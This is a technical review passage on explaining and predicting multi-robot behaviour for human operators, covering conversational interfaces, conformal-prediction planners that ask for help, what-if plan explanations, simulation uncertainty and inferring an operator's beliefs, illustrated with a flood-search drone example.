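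Operators in the field are unlikely to write logical formulas. MIRIAM, a chat program for uncrewed vehicles, lets them type questions such as when an underwater vehicle will finish a survey (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2017). The program interprets the question, looks up the answer in a database that holds the mission plan, vehicle status and mission reports, and puts it into a sentence. It recognises names from the mission plan and can handle follow-up questions such as "What about Survey1?"

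According to *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018), MIRIAM regularly requests information from the vehicles' control software to keep its database up to date. An arrival time is therefore based on the last update, and may be out of date if the control software has since changed the vehicle's plan, for example after detecting an obstacle.

MIRIAM uses a different source to explain why a vehicle is doing something. For *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) asked an expert to watch videos of missions and explain the vehicle's behaviour aloud. They turned these explanations into a decision tree, which the program compares with the current state and history of the mission. In one sample conversation, a user asks why the vehicle is spiralling upwards, and the program answers with medium confidence that it may be getting a satellite position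 fix or moving to a safe depth. When the user asks again later, the program gives only the position fix, with high confidence. Knowing which reason applies is useful to the operator because the two lead to different predictions.

There is modest evidence that such conversations help. *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) reports an evaluation in which MIRIAM helped operators maintain situation awareness. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, 2020), which covers the use of MIRIAM with several kinds of robot, notes that MIRIAM's explanations had earlier improved operators' mental models only marginally.

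A chat program can also misread what people type. *Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface* describes an experiment in which people reported information in ordinary language and then accepted or rejected the program's interpretation. The program was right 92% of the time, and people sometimes accepted its mistakes. A robot team's reply should therefore repeat the important parts of the question. "Drone 3 will reach Quay Street at 15:17" is safer than "15:17", because an operator who had asked about drone 2 could notice the mistake.

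### Planners that ask when they are unsure

Language models can also choose the robots' actions. The operator describes a mission in words, and the model proposes the next step. Language models can be confidently wrong, so the probability a model gives to a step is a poor guide to whether the step is right. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, correct for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of candidate actions with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

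1. The model proposes four next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability, as if it were answering a multiple-choice question.
3. The software keeps the options whose probability is at or above a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot asks the operator to choose.

The threshold comes from *N* practice scenarios in which people have marked the right action. Each scenario gets a score:

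score = 1 − probability the model gave to the right action

The designer chooses an acceptable error rate, *ε*. The software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the score at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up to a whole number, as *q*. The threshold is 1 − *q*.

With 19 practice scenarios and an error rate of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the 18th score is 0.75, so the threshold is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, or 25%. The operator tells drone 3 to check the school, but the map shows two schools. The model gives 48% to the primary school, 37% to the secondary school and less than 10% to each of the other options. Only the two schools are above the threshold, so the drone asks which one the operator means.

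If the new scenario comes from the same source as the practice ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, and whenever it is, the right action is in the set. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, though a worse model will lead to larger sets and more questions. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each practice scenario by the lowest probability the model gave to any of its right actions, so that the guarantee covers the whole task. They report that KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

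The 90% guarantee is an average over all scenarios, including those in which the robot asks for help. Suppose a drone asks in 40 scenarios out of 100, and the right action is always among the options it shows. All 10 permitted errors could then fall in the other 60 scenarios, and the drone would be right only 83% of the time when it acted without asking. So an operator can't assume that a drone that doesn't ask is 90% likely to be right. The guarantee also assumes that the operator always chooses correctly and that new scenarios resemble the practice ones, so it may not hold for a drone that practiced in a dry town and is sent to a flooded one.

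### A prediction set for each robot

The number of possible joint actions quickly becomes unmanageable as a team grows. Fifteen robots with 28 options each have about 5 × 10²¹ joint actions. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) avoids this problem by having the robots choose in turn, each taking into account the choices already made. The language model then scores only 15 × 28 = 420 options per round. Each robot also has its own set of candidate actions, so the operator can see which robot needs help.

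Wang and colleagues tested this method on simulated household tasks with up to 15 robots.

| Language model | Requests for help, target of 90% correct plans | Requests for help, target of 95% correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.4% of decisions | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 25% | 40% |

With GPT-3.5, 94.6% and 96.6% of plans were correct, so the method met both targets. All three models are now far behind the best available, and a current model would probably ask less often. But if each robot in a team of 15 asks the operator about 4.4% of its decisions, the operator gets roughly two questions every three rounds. Before asking the operator, a robot can ask its teammates to choose again in a different order. This removed the uncertainty in two of the five cases that Wang and colleagues tried.

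The test assumed that robots carry out every action without error, and it measured whether their plans were correct. An operator who wants to predict the robots needs to know what they will actually do, and a set that contains the right action may not contain the one a mistaken robot is about to take. Designers could adapt the method for prediction by labeling each practice scenario with what the robot did next instead of what it should have done. A set calibrated this way would contain the robot's actual next action 90% of the time, and an operator who saw only one action in it could plan around that action.

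### Can the operator believe the answer?

An answer is faithful if it reflects the process that selects the robot's action. MIRIAM's arrival times are fairly faithful because they come from the mission plan and the vehicle's own status. Its explanations are not, because they come from an expert's interpretation of the vehicle's behaviour. A software update that changes the vehicle's rules can make that interpretation wrong, even if it was accurate before.

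*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* treats the answers of Boggess and colleagues as reliable because the software generates them directly from the module that produces the behaviour. This slightly overstates their reliability. The software samples the policy's behaviour and describes it using features chosen by a designer, so it can miss rare actions and any reasons those features don't cover. The answers still reflect the policy much more closely than an onlooker's account would.

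Language models make the problem worse because they can produce a convincing answer with no connection to the robot's plan. If one request to a model selects drone 3's next action and another answers the operator's question, the answer may not match the action. In a safer design, the planner records its choice and the model only puts that record into words.

People's opinions of an explanation are not a good test of it. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by Hase and Bansal in which the explanations people considered good were not necessarily the ones that helped them predict what an agent would do. Similarly, in the comparison of charts and animations, participants got twice as many answers right with the charts but rated the two about equally on six of seven measures.

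Designers can test an answer's faithfulness by saving the robot's state when it answers, then running its real planner from that state many times. If the answer is "Quay Street" but the planner picks Quay Street in only 60 runs out of 100, the answer should have mentioned the alternative, even if the drone does go to Quay Street.

A faithful answer can still be wrong if the robot replans. If someone had asked where drone 3 would go next just before it left Mill Street for a heat signal, "Quay Street" would have been a faithful answer, but "Quay Street, unless it detects a heat signal first" would have been better.

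The software could also record its answers and correct them when the plan changes. MIRIAM already does part of this by alerting the operator when a vehicle's objectives change. While a drone's link is down, the ground station should mark its answers about that drone as unconfirmed.

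## Answering what-if questions

An operator who knows exactly what drone 2 will do next may still want it to do something else, such as inspect the bridge. To show the downsides of that change, the software has to predict what would happen if the drone inspected the bridge and compare that with what would happen otherwise.

### Three kinds of what-if query

A planner needs the current state of the robots and their surroundings, a model of how actions and events change that state, the goals, and the actions the robots may take. A what-if query changes at least one of these. The software then makes a new plan or simulates what would happen.

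| Query | Example | What the software changes | How it finds the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different command now | What if drone 2 goes to the bridge first? | The goals or the allowed actions | Makes a new plan that includes the command |
| A different future event | What if the river rises half a metre by 16:00? | The model, which now includes the higher water | Simulates the present plan, then replans if it fails |
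| A different past choice | What if drone 3 had stayed on Mill Street at 15:12? | The state, which goes back to 15:12, and the allowed actions, which no longer include the diversion | Simulates from 15:12 onwards |

A question about a future event has two useful answers, one assuming the drones keep to their current plan and one assuming they adapt it. For example, if the river rises, the current plan might leave six houses unsearched, while a revised plan might leave only one. An operator who saw only the second figure might not realise how much depends on the drones replanning in time.

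Answering a what-if question about the past requires a record of what happened. If the wind picked up at 15:14, the simulation should include that wind, because it would have blown whatever drone 3 did. But the simulation should leave out anything that resulted from the drone's original choice, such as its arrival over another street. Omitting the wind would give an answer about a typical afternoon rather than the one in question, while keeping the effects of the original choice would mix what happened with what would have happened.

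Some "why" questions are also what-if queries. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), which deals with vehicles in traffic, treats "Why did you not turn right?" as a question about what would have happened if the vehicle had turned right. According to *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of explanation in robotics, the alternatives should be feasible. Learning that drone 2 would have gone to the bridge if its battery had been full doesn't help the operator much if there is no time to charge it.

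### From a question to a second plan

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, collected 168 questions from 15 people about plans for three different tasks. About 90% asked why the plan did one thing rather than another. People wanted to know why the planner had not added an action, removed it, replaced it with another, changed the order of two actions or moved an action to a different time. Each of these questions implies an alternative plan, which the software can construct:

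1. The user chooses a type of question from a menu and fills in the details.
2. The software turns the question into a constraint, *φ*.
3. It adds the constraint to the original planning problem, *Π*. Every plan for the new problem, *Π* × *φ*, is also a valid plan for *Π*, but it satisfies the constraint as well.
4. The original planner solves the new problem.
5. The software checks the new plan against the original problem and displays the two plans side by side, with the differences in colour.
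6. The user accepts one of the plans or asks another question, which can add a further constraint.

To force an action into the plan, the software creates a fact, such as "drone 2 has inspected the bridge", and adds it to the goals. The fact starts out false, and only the inspection can make it true. To forbid an action outside a certain time window, the software creates a fact that starts out true and that the action would make false if it happened outside the window. The goals require this fact to be true at the end. The planner needs no changes because the new problem is in the same language as the old one.

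In a warehouse example, a robot named Tom prepares two shelves while another, Jerry, delivers both pallets. The plan takes 20.003 minutes. A user asks why Tom doesn't pick up the second pallet, since Tom passes the shelf where it is waiting. A new plan in which Tom picks it up takes 23.502 minutes. The timings show that this plan takes longer because Jerry has to wait for Tom to clear a shelf before it can unload the first pallet.

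Krarup and colleagues tested the system on 20 volunteers, half of whom saw the two plans without the coloured differences and highlighted costs. Median satisfaction with the explanations was 4 out of 5 with the highlighting and 3 without. The difference was statistically significant, but the published p-value is consistent with a test that treated each answer, rather than each person, as an independent observation, which would overstate the certainty. The study did not measure how well participants could predict the effect of a change. Several participants wanted the reasons in words, because a comparison of two timetables left them to work out the reasons themselves.

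### Sending drone 2 to the bridge

Suppose the four drones need 40 minutes to finish the search, and the water should reach the last street in 50. The operator asks what would happen if drone 2 inspected the bridge first. The trip and inspection take six minutes. Drone 2 has to hold its position in the wind over the river, so it uses two percentage points of battery a minute, or 12 in total.

| | Present plan | Bridge first |
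|---|---|---|
| Search finishes after | 40 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Drone 2's battery reserve on landing | 20% | 8% |
| Bridge inspected | Not during the search | Within 6 minutes |

If the bridge is sound, the truck can cross an hour earlier. The operator now has to decide whether that chance is worth a six-minute delay and a small battery reserve. The planner cannot make this decision unless someone has specified how much each matters.

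The six-minute difference is the delay caused by the command only if each plan is the best possible for its problem. Adding a constraint can never improve the best possible plan, but planners often stop at one that is merely good. In tests by Krarup and colleagues, randomly chosen constraints on harder problems often led to better plans than the original, because they steered the planner away from a poor part of its search. If the "bridge first" plan had taken 38 minutes, that would have shown that the present plan could be improved, even without the inspection. So the software should give the planner similar time for both problems, and replace the original plan if the comparison reveals a better one.

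### Which goals exclude one another

An operator who sees only one alternative in the table might also wrongly conclude that inspecting the bridge first always leaves drone 2 with a reserve of 8%. Another plan that inspects the bridge first might give one of drone 2's streets to drone 1, so that drone 2 lands with 11% and the search takes 49 minutes.

Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, point out that two plans may differ in ways unrelated to the what-if question. Their method finds what all possible alternatives have in common, rather than comparing two plans. It looks for minimal unsolvable goal subsets, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together but that become achievable if any one goal is dropped.

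Suppose the operator wants three things:

- *B*: drone 2 inspects the bridge first.
- *F*: the search finishes within 47 minutes.
- *R*: drone 2 lands with at least 10% battery.

The first bridge plan sends drone 2 to the bridge first (*B*) and meets the 47-minute finish (*F*). The plan with the reassigned street achieves *B* and keeps the 10% reserve (*R*), and the present plan achieves *F* and *R*. If no plan achieves all three, {*B*, *F*, *R*} is a minimal unsolvable subset, and the answer to "What if drone 2 goes to the bridge first?" is that the operator would have to give up either the 47-minute finish or the 10% reserve. This answer is more useful than a second timetable because it shows the operator what to trade.

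One way to find these subsets is to test all the goals together and, whenever a set is unsolvable, test each smaller set that leaves out one of its goals. The example needs four tests, one for the full set and three for the pairs. In the worst case, the number of tests doubles with each extra goal, and 15 goals have 32,768 subsets. A question about one goal is easier to answer because the software can hold that goal fixed and look for conflicts only among the others.

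The conflicts also depend on the situation. In an example by Eifler and colleagues, a truck with 13 units of fuel can deliver any two of three packages, but with 16 units it can deliver all three. A fresh battery for drone 2 would likewise remove the conflict in the flood search.

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, tested whether such answers help people choose goals. They analysed results from 100 people in each of three tasks, half of whom could ask why a plan did not satisfy a goal. Each goal was worth points, and participants earned more money for a higher total. Those who could ask questions did significantly better throughout a family-scheduling task, and from about the halfway point in a delivery task. They had no significant overall advantage in a Mars rover task with 102 minimal conflicts. The researchers excluded people who could ask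 questions but never did. This may have left a more motivated group than the one without questions, so the measured benefit is probably larger than the benefit of simply offering the feature.

*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) describes an earlier pilot with six planning researchers. Almost all of them began with a set of goals that was impossible to achieve. The tool only answered questions about an existing plan, so most complained that they couldn't ask why their selection had failed. The larger study let participants ask that question.

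### Simulating the alternatives

A plan gives a single finishing time, but heat signals, radio failures and gusts of wind will change it. The software can estimate how often "bridge first" would be late by simulating it many times with different random events. If 310 of 1,000 simulated runs finish after the water has reached the last street, the estimated chance of finishing late is 31%.

The standard error measures how much this estimate would typically vary if the software repeated the whole exercise. Count each late run as 1 and each punctual run as 0, and let *p* be the simulator's true probability of a late finish. The variance of one run is

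*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The variance of the average of *n* independent runs is this figure divided by *n*, and the standard error is its square root:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.015

This is about 1.5 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either way runs from about 28% to 34%.

That range doesn't include error in the simulator itself, because the formula only accounts for the limited number of runs. Suppose there is a 20% chance of heavy rain, which would make the search late 70% of the time, but the simulator never includes it. The real chance of a late finish is then 0.8 × 31% + 0.2 × 70%, or about 39%. Running a million simulations without heavy rain would reduce the standard error to 0.05 percentage points, but the estimate would still be about 31%.

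The operator mainly needs the difference between the two plans. If the present plan is late in 12% of runs and the bridge-first plan in 31%, the difference is 19 percentage points. With separate random events for each plan, this difference has a standard error of 1.8 points. The software can reduce this error by running both plans on the same simulated afternoons, so that a gust that delays one also affects the other. If both plans are late in 10% of afternoons, only the bridge-first plan in 21%, and only the present plan in 2%, the standard error falls to 1.4 points. But if the simulator leaves out rain for both plans, the difference between them may still be wrong.

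### Comparing courses of action

A course of action is one of several plans an operator could approve. *Challenges in Collaborative HRI for Remote Robot Teams* (2019) recommends letting a supervisor choose among these plans, modify them or approve only part of one. Partial approval requires a new forecast. If the operator approves sending drone 2 to the bridge but not giving one of its streets to drone 1, the forecast of an 11% reserve no longer applies.

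*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that recalculates a whole team's plan. The operator asks one or more questions, such as "Why is robot 1 not assigned to this task?", which together define a different division of the work. The system works out a new schedule and routes, then reports the main differences in a few sentences. If the operator's proposal is impossible, the system explains why, for example because a robot lacks the equipment it needs or the tasks would happen in the wrong order.

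To keep the answer short, the system reports differences in time only if they exceed 10%. It would report an increase from 40 to 46 minutes, which is 15%. It would not report Drone 2's shrinking battery reserve, because it compares only task assignments and durations. A designer adapting the method for the flood search would have to add battery level as a separate measure, with a limit based on the danger rather than the percentage change.

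Schneider and colleagues tested the system on 22 people, each of whom judged six plans for a simulated search and rescue. The explanations significantly improved people's ability to find and correct errors, and the robot teams performed better as a result. This user study is the most relevant to an operator of several robots because it tested people's decisions about a whole team, not just their opinions of the explanations.

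Augmented reality could show the alternatives where they would happen. A responder wearing a headset on the riverbank might see both of drone 2's possible routes, each labelled with its finishing time. Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes, in *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust*, propose a related display for a person and a drone searching for hidden mines. When the drone makes a discovery, the headset would alternate between the old and new estimates of where the mines are, and a voice would describe the change and how certain it is. They built a prototype but didn't test it. The alert compares the estimates before and after a real observation, so it would still need a planner to answer questions about choices the person has not made.

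### Digital twins and learned world models

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a machine and its surroundings that exchanges data with the real ones. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone system in which operators can simulate a mission, send commands to the real drones and follow their progress in the same interface. Operators can easily try a command before giving it, but the display has to mark simulated drones clearly, or an operator could mistake a simulation for a real mission.

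With a digital twin, people can explore alternatives by trying them instead of asking questions. *Practice Makes Perfect* (O'Keefe, McCutchan et al., 2025) describes a study in which 24 people steered a real rover with a mechanical arm to set up radio antennas in a mock lunar mission. One group first did a practice run with a virtual copy of the rover. That group finished the real task 28% faster, made 85% fewer unrecoverable errors, and had lower cognitive load and better situation awareness.

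The other group had no practice. The researchers chose this comparison because the first realistic run of a space mission is often the mission itself. The comparison shows that a practice run in the twin is better than none, but a much cruder simulator might have helped as much. The twin also turned faster than the real rover, taking about 6.5 seconds for a full turn instead of about 7.6. That difference may not matter to someone learning the controls, but it would matter to an operator who relied on the twin for exact timings.

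A learned world model replaces some or all of the hand-built simulator with a neural network. Engineers train the network on recordings to predict the next state, or the next camera image, from the current one and the robot's action. To answer a what-if query, the software feeds in the alternative action, uses the prediction as the new starting point and repeats the process. Engineers don't have to write equations for effects such as the wind around a bridge, but small prediction errors still add up over a long forecast.

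The training data can also hide the effect of an action. Suppose operators have only sent drones to the bridge on calm days, when an inspection uses one percentage point of battery a minute. On a windy day, the network may then predict that drone 2 will land with 14% battery instead of 8%. Operators can train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar conditions, but networks trained on the same calm days may all make the same mistake. Test flights in wind would provide the missing data more reliably.

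### Ambiguous questions

In the question "What if drone 2 goes to the bridge first?", "first" could mean before drone 2 searches its streets or before any other drone reaches the bridge. "Goes to" may also mean "inspects", in which case a planner that uses only the literal meaning might have drone 2 fly over the bridge without inspecting it.

Krarup and colleagues met this problem in their warehouse. When the user asked why Tom didn't prepare shelf 4, the planner added that action, but nothing used the shelf, and the job took 23 minutes. When they required the action to contribute to a goal, the new plan used the shelf but took 29 minutes. Neither answer is wrong, so the software needs to find out which one the user wants.

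Language models let people ask questions in their own words, but add a new source of mistakes. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to identify the type of question and the goals it concerns. Conventional software then finds the conflicts, and the model puts the result into a sentence. The type of question affects the answer even when the calculation is the same. In the flood search, the system would answer "no" to "Can drone 2 go to the bridge first?" because it assumes that the operator wants to keep every goal the present plan achieves. If the operator asked "What if drone 2 goes to the bridge first?", it would list the goals that could be given up to allow it.

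A study in which 131 people planned a family's afternoon compared this system with a menu of fixed questions. The model, GPT-4.1-mini, correctly identified both the type and the goals of 91 of 100 sampled questions. Most failures led to an unnecessary request for clarification or an answer without the required calculation. Current models are much more capable and would probably make fewer mistakes. But participants could only ask about goals already on the list, so the study did not test the harder task of translating a new goal, such as "keep drone 2 away from the power lines".

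People who used the language model found the explanations more helpful than those who used the menu did, but their plans were not significantly better, averaging 20.8 out of 27 points against 20.5. The system also suggested questions, because people in a pilot study had struggled to think of any. Participants picked a suggestion 62% of the time. Suggestions avoid ambiguous wording, but they may also steer an operator away from asking a question that nobody anticipated.

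### Slow answers

The planner has to produce the second plan while the operator can still use it. Krarup and colleagues added random constraints to 12 standard planning problems, giving 840 new problems. For each original problem, the median increase in planning time was under four seconds. The largest increase was almost two minutes, and the planner found no solution to 86 of the 840 problems within the time limit, which was six minutes for the hardest problem and three minutes for the others. These times are for the first plan the planner found, so an operator who wants a good plan may have to wait longer.

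Follow-up questions can take even longer to answer because the constraints accumulate. The researchers added up to 12 constraints, one at a time, to each of 30 problems. The planner could still solve 20 of the problems within five minutes with all 12 constraints in place. Participants in the user study asked only about five questions on average, and just three problems became unsolvable within the time limit before that many constraints had been added.

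If the software runs out of time while searching for a plan, it should report that it hasn't found one yet, rather than that none exists. An operator who believed the goal was impossible might give up on a good idea.

Another remedy is to calculate the conflicts between goals beforehand, as the 2022 study did, so answers are ready when people ask. This works while the goals and the situation stay the same, but a rising river or a draining battery can make the stored answers wrong. Faster methods are therefore more useful in an emergency. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler et al., 2020) reports new algorithms that vastly outperform the earlier ones, and extends them to goals about the order of events.

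### When others respond to the change

In the table for the bridge inspection, only drone 2's actions change. But if drone 4 leaves to recharge during those six minutes, drone 2 is not there to take over as relay, so drone 3 loses its link. The software therefore has to replan for the whole team, using the same rules the drones use to share out work.

An autonomous system can only estimate how people and vehicles outside the team will respond. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* handles questions such as "What if vehicle 1 had stopped?" by sampling many possible continuations of the traffic and finding one in which vehicle 1 stops and the other vehicles have reacted to it. Estimates are less precise for rare actions because few samples contain them. If vehicle 1 stops in only 2% of 1,000 samples, a probability estimated at 31% from those 20 samples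 would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

The samples may also differ in other ways. Vehicle 1 may have stopped in some of them because a pedestrian stepped out, which would slow the other vehicles anyway. To isolate the effect of stopping, the simulator should force vehicle 1 to stop in otherwise ordinary traffic and let the other road users react.

In military wargaming, planners work through a course of action by considering how the enemy might deliberately respond and what they themselves would do next. *Human Machine Teaming Elements of AI-enabled Course of Action Wargaming* (Dominguez, McDermott and Brown, 2020) reports interviews with six experts about software to support this work. One found it hard to visualise several enemy courses of action at once. The paper concludes that the software should show actions, reactions and counteractions over time. It also proposes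 showing how likely each enemy option is, so that planners can decide how long to spend on it. This was design work and did not test whether the software led to better plans.

The number of possible futures grows quickly. Three plans, four enemy reactions to each plan and three responses to each reaction make 36 futures. Showing only the most probable reaction keeps the display simple but can hide a less likely one that would be disastrous, so the display should include both.

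### Models that fit only the present plan

A model that has been accurate under the present plan can still be wrong about an alternative. Suppose every drone turns back automatically at 25% battery, but the planner's model leaves out this rule. Under the present plan, drone 2 finishes its streets just as it reaches 25% and lands with 20%, so the omission makes no difference. If the drone inspected the bridge first, it would reach 25% and fly home before searching all the houses, so the model's forecast of 46 minutes and an 8% reserve would be wrong.

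Operators can also find such errors by asking what-if questions. Schneider and colleagues allow that someone may have given the system wrong information, such as an incorrect speed for one of the robots. If the system answers that a fast drone would take longer than a slow one, the operator has a reason to check the speeds. Their study supports this use, but it works best for mistakes that produce an odd result, and a missing battery rule produces a plausible one.

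Small errors can also combine. Russell Bernal and colleagues describe how the estimated position of an object seen by a drone's camera depends on the terrain map, the satellite position fix, the camera angle and the timing of the data. For example, if a drone is 50 metres above flat ground and its camera angle is off by two degrees, an object directly below appears about 2 metres from its true position. If the camera points 60 degrees away from vertical, the same error moves the object by about 7 metres. Satellite positioning can add another 1 to 3 metres, which may be enough to show a person on the wrong roof.

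They propose testing the model from single components to complete missions, from pure simulation to real flights, and from simple tasks to complex ones. For what-if analysis, the tests should also include actions the drones rarely take, because routine flights only show whether the model correctly predicts what the drones usually do.

### Trusting a precise number

An estimate of 31% looks more certain than it is, and adding a standard error of 1.5 percentage points can make this worse. An operator who sees "31% ± 1.5" could reasonably assume that the margin covers all the uncertainty, but it excludes uncertainty about the rain.

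Showing the uncertainty behind a recommendation may help. In an experiment that Luebbers and colleagues describe, people searched for simulated mines with advice from a drone. When they saw only arrows showing where to go, some trusted the arrows completely and others often ignored them. When they also saw a map of where the mines probably were, their trust fell between these extremes, and they departed from the suggested route more often. They rated the arrows and map together as more trustworthy and easier to interpret than either display alone. These results do not show that people became better at rejecting bad advice in particular. In a test by Tatasciore and colleagues, accurate confidence labels did not improve decisions overall.

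Another way is to show what would change the choice. Each extra minute at the bridge delays the search by a minute and uses two percentage points of drone 2's battery. If the inspection took ten minutes instead of six, the search would finish just as the water reached the last street, and the drone would land with an empty battery. An operator who has watched earlier inspections can judge whether ten minutes is likely, but has no comparable way to check a figure of 31%.

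The software can also compare its past forecasts with what happened, but only for the plans that operators chose. If operators tend to reject plans that are forecast to go badly, nobody finds out whether those forecasts were too pessimistic. Rehearsals can fill part of this gap, because drones can fly both plans on a training ground when nobody needs rescuing.

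## How robots infer what the operator knows and will do

To decide whether to stay with the two people on the roof or fly back to report, drone 3 needs a theory-of-mind model of the operator.

### What the model contains

A theory-of-mind model for the flood search might have these parts:

| Part | Example | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the world | The bridge is open | Reports the operator has opened; orders that make sense only if the bridge is open |
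| Goals | Reach the school before the water does | Orders so far |
| Attention | Watching the west bank | The part of the map on the screen |
| Workload | Dealing with three alerts at once | Slow replies, unread messages |
| Beliefs about the robots | Drone 3 always stays with anyone it finds | Questions and corrections |
| Likely next action | Send the boat to Mill Street | Calculated from the other parts |

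Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017), in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, argue that a robot should track its human partner's mental state as well as the physical state of the world. They illustrate this with an invented search-and-rescue mission. A robot works out that its partner needs a medical kit and doesn't know where to find one, so it leaves its own kit in a hallway the partner will use and tells the partner about it. Later it borrows equipment from another team without telling its partner, whose workload is already high.

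They distinguish a model of the human from a model of the human's own understanding, possibly mistaken, of the task and the robot. The first would include the operator's belief that Mill Street is empty, which helps predict where the operator will send the boat. The second would include the operator's belief that drone 3 always stays with anyone it finds, which helps predict how the operator will interpret the drone's return. A drone with an accurate first model could still surprise the operator because its second model was wrong.

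The second model is also harder to build. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot can learn much of it only through continued interaction. An operator's orders regularly give clues to what they believe about the town, but what they expect of a drone may become clear only when the drone does something different.

### Working backwards from actions

A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and works out which goals would explain them. In the version set out by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, the observer assumes that people are noisily rational and applies Bayes' rule:

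P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, the estimated probability of the goal before the person did anything. The term before it is the probability of the observed actions if the person had that goal.

Bayes' rule works in the same way for beliefs. Suppose drone 2 has found that the bridge is closed and has sent a report, but the operator may not have read it. The software gives a probability of 0.5 that the operator knows. The operator then orders a truck across the bridge. An operator who knew about the closure would do this with probability 0.05, perhaps by mistake, and one who didn't know would do it with probability 0.6. The new probability that the operator knows is

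(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.025 ÷ 0.325 ≈ 0.08

If the operator had not sent the truck, the probability would have risen only to 0.70, because an operator who thinks the bridge is open may have other reasons to keep the truck back.

The software also uses the result to predict the next action. It multiplies the probability of each belief by the probability of the action under that belief, and adds the products. Before the first order, the probability that the operator would send a truck was 0.33. After it, the probability that the operator will send a second truck is 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.6, or about 0.56, if the operator has learned nothing since.

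When the software infers beliefs from a series of actions, it also has to allow for those beliefs changing along the way. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a formula in which the person alternately acts on a belief and updates it after seeing the result. Suppose a warning about the bridge appears on the operator's screen just after the truck sets off, with an 80% chance that the operator notices it. The probability that the operator knows about the bridge rises from 0.08 to 0.82. A minute later the truck is still on its way. If an operator who knew would let it continue with probability 0.1, and one who didn't know with probability 0.95, the estimate falls to 0.32, which gives the software good reason to doubt that the operator noticed the warning.

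### Do people reason this way?

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning as an account of how people understand each other. Sixteen people watched a dot move through simple mazes and judged which of three marked places it was heading for. A model in which the dot could change its goal correlated at 0.97 with their average judgements. A model that considered only the dot's latest movement did almost as well, at 0.96. It failed mainly when the latest movement fitted two goals but the earlier route pointed to one of them.

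In a third experiment, on prediction, 23 people saw one or more complete routes and then judged which of two routes the same dot would take from a new starting point. Their judgements correlated at 0.96 with a model that allowed for a stop on the way, and at −0.03 with a model that had a single final goal. Both models used Bayes' rule, so a designer's choice of which goals to include can matter more than the method of inference.

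These models inferred only goals, because they assumed that the dot knew the whole maze. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presented a later model that inferred beliefs and desires together. In one scenario, a student leaves an office to buy lunch and sees a Korean food truck. The student walks past it to check a parking space behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and returns to the Korean one. People concluded that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected a Mexican truck behind the building, although no such truck appeared in the scene.

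For a single action, the model multiplies four probabilities:

P(what the person sees | situation) × P(new belief | old belief, what the person sees) × P(action | new belief, desires) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The first two factors help a robot infer what an operator at a screen knows. A report that never arrived cannot have changed the operator's beliefs, and one that appeared for two seconds behind another window probably didn't.

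Across 73 scenarios, the model's estimates correlated with people's judgements of desires (0.91) and beliefs (0.78). A version that assumed the student's beliefs were always true had correlations of 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. A simple formula based on the direction of movement did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62). The formula's weights had to be fitted to each experiment, while the full model also worked in a second experiment, where people inferred the positions of hidden food carts from someone's route.

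Both papers compare models with the judgements of people who watched animated dots or students, which had no real beliefs. The experiments are good evidence that inverse planning resembles human intuition, but they don't show how accurate it would be about a real operator.

### Predicting what a teammate knows

Kolb and Feigh (2024), in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, did compare a model's estimates with what real people knew. Their participants cooked soup with a robot in a simple video game, in which each person could see only a half-circle in front of their character. Every 30 seconds the game paused for two multiple-choice questions, such as how many more soups the team could make. The software predicted each person's answers in three steps:

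1. It updated the robot's record of the kitchen with whatever the robot could see.
2. It copied to a second record only the changes that the person could also have seen.
3. It answered the question from the second record, as the person would.

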